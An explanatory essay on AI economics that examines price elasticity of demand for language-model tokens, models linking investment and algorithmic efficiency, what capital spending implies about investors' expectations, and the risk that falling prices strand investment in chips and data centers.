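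Cloud computing is an older market for the same kind of resource, and demand there doesn't seem very elastic either. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), which reviews this research, cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. More recent estimates are about 0.5 in one study and averages of 0.63 to 0.94 in another. The studies use different methods, so the drop may not be real, but one would expect elasticity to fall as a market matures.

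The spending data also weakened in 2026. In June, Fortune cited an index from the data firm Silicon Data showing that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. That month, the trading firm Citadel Securities noted that the index had started to fall, according to Roytburg. EconoTimes reports that one measure of elasticity on OpenRouter was 5.5 in the second quarter but only 1.2 between October and mid-November. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, sees this as a challenge to the idea that increased use makes up for falling prices, but warns that OpenRouter covers only part of the market and that its users are mostly developers and other enthusiasts.

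According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. The median company in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median company overall. The top group cut its spending per employee by nearly 10% in August and raised it by 9% in October. Ramp's economist nevertheless told Phillips (*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026) that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

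The strongest evidence on the other side is Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 13.6 times as much as a year earlier, according to Tunguz. Nearly half of its revenue comes through direct contracts and cloud marketplaces, which Ramp's card data miss. But Anthropic also released much better models over that year and may have taken customers from competitors, so its growth doesn't show how the whole market responds to price.

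The most advanced models may also form a separate market from the cheap ones. Dubach cites a survey in which open-weight models accounted for 19% of companies' tokens but only 4% of their spending. Customers who always want the best model pay for its growing use of tokens, so their bills could stay nearly as high even if the price of last year's performance collapsed.

The evidence on whether people are finding new uses for AI is mixed. OpenRouter reports that accounts that behave like agents increased their share of tokens sent on its platform from 19% in December 2025 to 79% by November. Agents make some tasks practical that no one would do in a chat window, but they also use far more tokens for tasks that people already did with AI. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late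 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If agents worked around the clock, that share would be closer to a seventh, or 14%. Businesses still seem to use AI mainly while their employees are at work, though those employees may be using it for new tasks.

Together, the data suggest a short-run elasticity of around 1 or somewhat less. Spending still grew quickly over the full year, but better models and wider adoption probably contributed more than lower prices.

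### Two models of the feedback loop

Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), simulates how investment and efficiency affect each other. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, ordinary equipment, AI chips, and research into better hardware and software. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Output then rises, and the planner puts part of the increase back into AI.

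The model assumes that research has diminishing returns and that expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra. Users can also set physical limits on how efficient chips can become. If investment slows, efficiency grows more slowly, AI takes over fewer new tasks, and there is less extra output to reinvest, so a slowdown can reinforce itself just as a boom can.

In the basic version, the planner knows the future and maximizes the benefit to consumers, whereas real companies compete, make mistakes and may build too much. Optional versions add uncertainty about how quickly AI will take over tasks, or investors who ignore how their research benefits others. The model also treats better algorithms as equally useful at every scale, although the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the largest gains depend on scale. Because the model assumes that research makes AI more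 efficient, its simulations can't test whether heavy spending has that effect.

Cunningham and colleagues add a similar loop to their model of AI research. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computation, which in turn makes AI better. They assume that a 1% rise in revenue increases each kind of investment by 1%, and that research alone, without help from better AI, has diminishing returns. Leaving out data, and measuring capability by effective compute, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

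research loop + s + (r × w × s) > 1

Here s is the percentage rise in revenue from a 1% rise in effective compute, r is the returns to research, and w is the weight of computation in research. The first term is the effect of better AI on AI research. Their estimate that each point on the capabilities index raises research productivity by 9%, when self-sustaining progress needs 15%, puts this term at 0.09/0.15, or 0.6. The second term covers larger training runs, and the third covers more computation for research. With r at 1 and w at two thirds, the condition is:

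0.6 + s + 0.67s > 1, or s > 0.24

In this rough calculation, a 10% gain in effective compute would have to raise revenue by about 2.4%. That seems a modest requirement, but a price war or a saturated market could push s close to zero, and nobody has measured s well. If revenue stopped paying for more chips, only the research loop would remain. At 0.6, that loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, so progress would gradually slow. Cunningham and colleagues also expect effects through the wider economy to be slower than the research loop, and they note that shortages of power or capital could limit the growth of computation.

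### Spending as a sign of expectations

Companies buy equipment for the profits they expect it to earn, so their investment is evidence of something about their forecasts. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used this idea to work out how much progress the largest investors, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, must expect. These companies' combined capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022 and is expected to reach about $1.09 trillion in 2027.

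In Wachter and Wachter's model, a company keeps investing until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. The amount of equipment it wants is proportional to its productivity. Wachter and Wachter found that productivity would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment they project through 2027. With that rise, a company with $100 billion of equipment would want $270 billion, so it would have to buy $170 billion more on top of normal replacements.

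This estimate doesn't isolate algorithmic efficiency, because a company's equipment could become more productive either when AI models need less computation or when customers will pay more for what they can do. The estimate also assumes that companies invest only what they expect to earn back. If they are too optimistic, or spend partly out of fear of falling behind, productivity may rise much less. The investment figures also provide little information about later years. The model's estimate of added cumulative GDP growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, depending on whether similar jumps follow.

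In the model, productivity jumps for reasons unrelated to spending, and companies respond by investing more. An investment boom could therefore accompany rapid progress even if spending had no effect on progress. Spending probably does have some effect, but a simple correlation between the two will exaggerate it.

Even when investment comes before efficiency gains, it may not have caused them, because a company that expects models to become much more useful next year has to order its chips this year. Natural experiments, such as those involving wartime aircraft plants and vaccine policies, largely avoid this problem.

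### Efficiency as a condition for investment

Investment may also depend on efficiency in a more basic way. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, starts from the observation that training has steeply diminishing returns. The part of a model's loss that training can reduce is proportional to:

C^(−0.063)

Lu illustrates the argument with an exponent of 0.063 relating reducible loss to training computation. With this exponent, each 10% cut in reducible loss multiplies the computation needed by about 5.3, and halving the loss multiplies it by about 60,000. If efficiency never improved, costs would rise by the same factors and soon exceed any company's budget. If efficiency tripled in the meantime, the first 10% cut would multiply costs by about 1.8.

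Lu also calculates how far the reducible loss would fall if developers used a constant amount of physical resources, such as electricity, each year and kept adding to the computation they had accumulated. After ten years, the loss would be 14% lower without any efficiency gains, 25% lower if efficiency doubled every two years, and 31% lower if it doubled every 16 months. Efficiency here includes better chips as well as better methods.

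The argument is strongest for the first stage of training, where the relationship between computation and loss is best established. Developers can make up for a lack of efficiency gains for a while by spending more, and a small reduction in loss may be very valuable if it makes a model useful for new work. But if efficiency gains stopped, developers would eventually have little reason to keep enlarging their training runs. Rapid efficiency gains may therefore be one reason the investment boom has lasted this long.

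### Falling prices and stranded investment

Falling prices can also leave earlier investors with equipment that never pays for itself. Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million and expects to earn $30 million a year from them for five years, after running costs, or $150 million in total. If cheaper new chips push those earnings down by 30% each year, the total is:

30 + 21 + 14.7 + 10.3 + 7.2 = $83 million

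The company loses $17 million, although the chips work as well as they did on the first day.

Better methods are less risky for chip owners than better chips, because old chips can often run the new methods too. If a method triples the number of tokens each chip produces and the price per token falls by two thirds, a chip that stays fully used earns as much as before. The owner earns less only if customers don't buy enough of the extra tokens, so the risk of stranded investment also depends on how much demand grows as prices fall.

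So far, chips have become more valuable rather than less. Specialized cloud companies charged 48% more to rent them out in November than a year earlier, according to Tunguz. Phillips argues that rising rents and falling token prices are making profits less likely for the AI industry. But providers also need less chip time per token as their methods improve. If rents rise by 48% while methods become three times as efficient, the cost per token still falls by about half:

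1.48 / 3 = 0.49

A provider's margin shrinks only if its prices fall by more than that.

Rents could drop quickly if the supply of chips caught up with demand. Customers currently pay for only part of the buildout. In *Full Transcript*, an interview, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that spending on generative AI outside China came to $110 billion in the year to June 2026. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter studied invested $560 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Dubach. A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) implies that private US firms will invest about $280 billion in AI this year, with investment per employee up by about half from 2025. Chips and buildings last several years, so one year's sales don't have to cover that year's investment, but sales must keep growing quickly to justify it.

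Companies that borrowed to build data centers before finding tenants are the most exposed. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds for such projects could be vulnerable if token prices fall. Losses on those bonds would make lenders more cautious about financing more data centers. Computing capacity would then grow more slowly, and so would the research that depends on it, unless developers moved chips from serving customers to running experiments.
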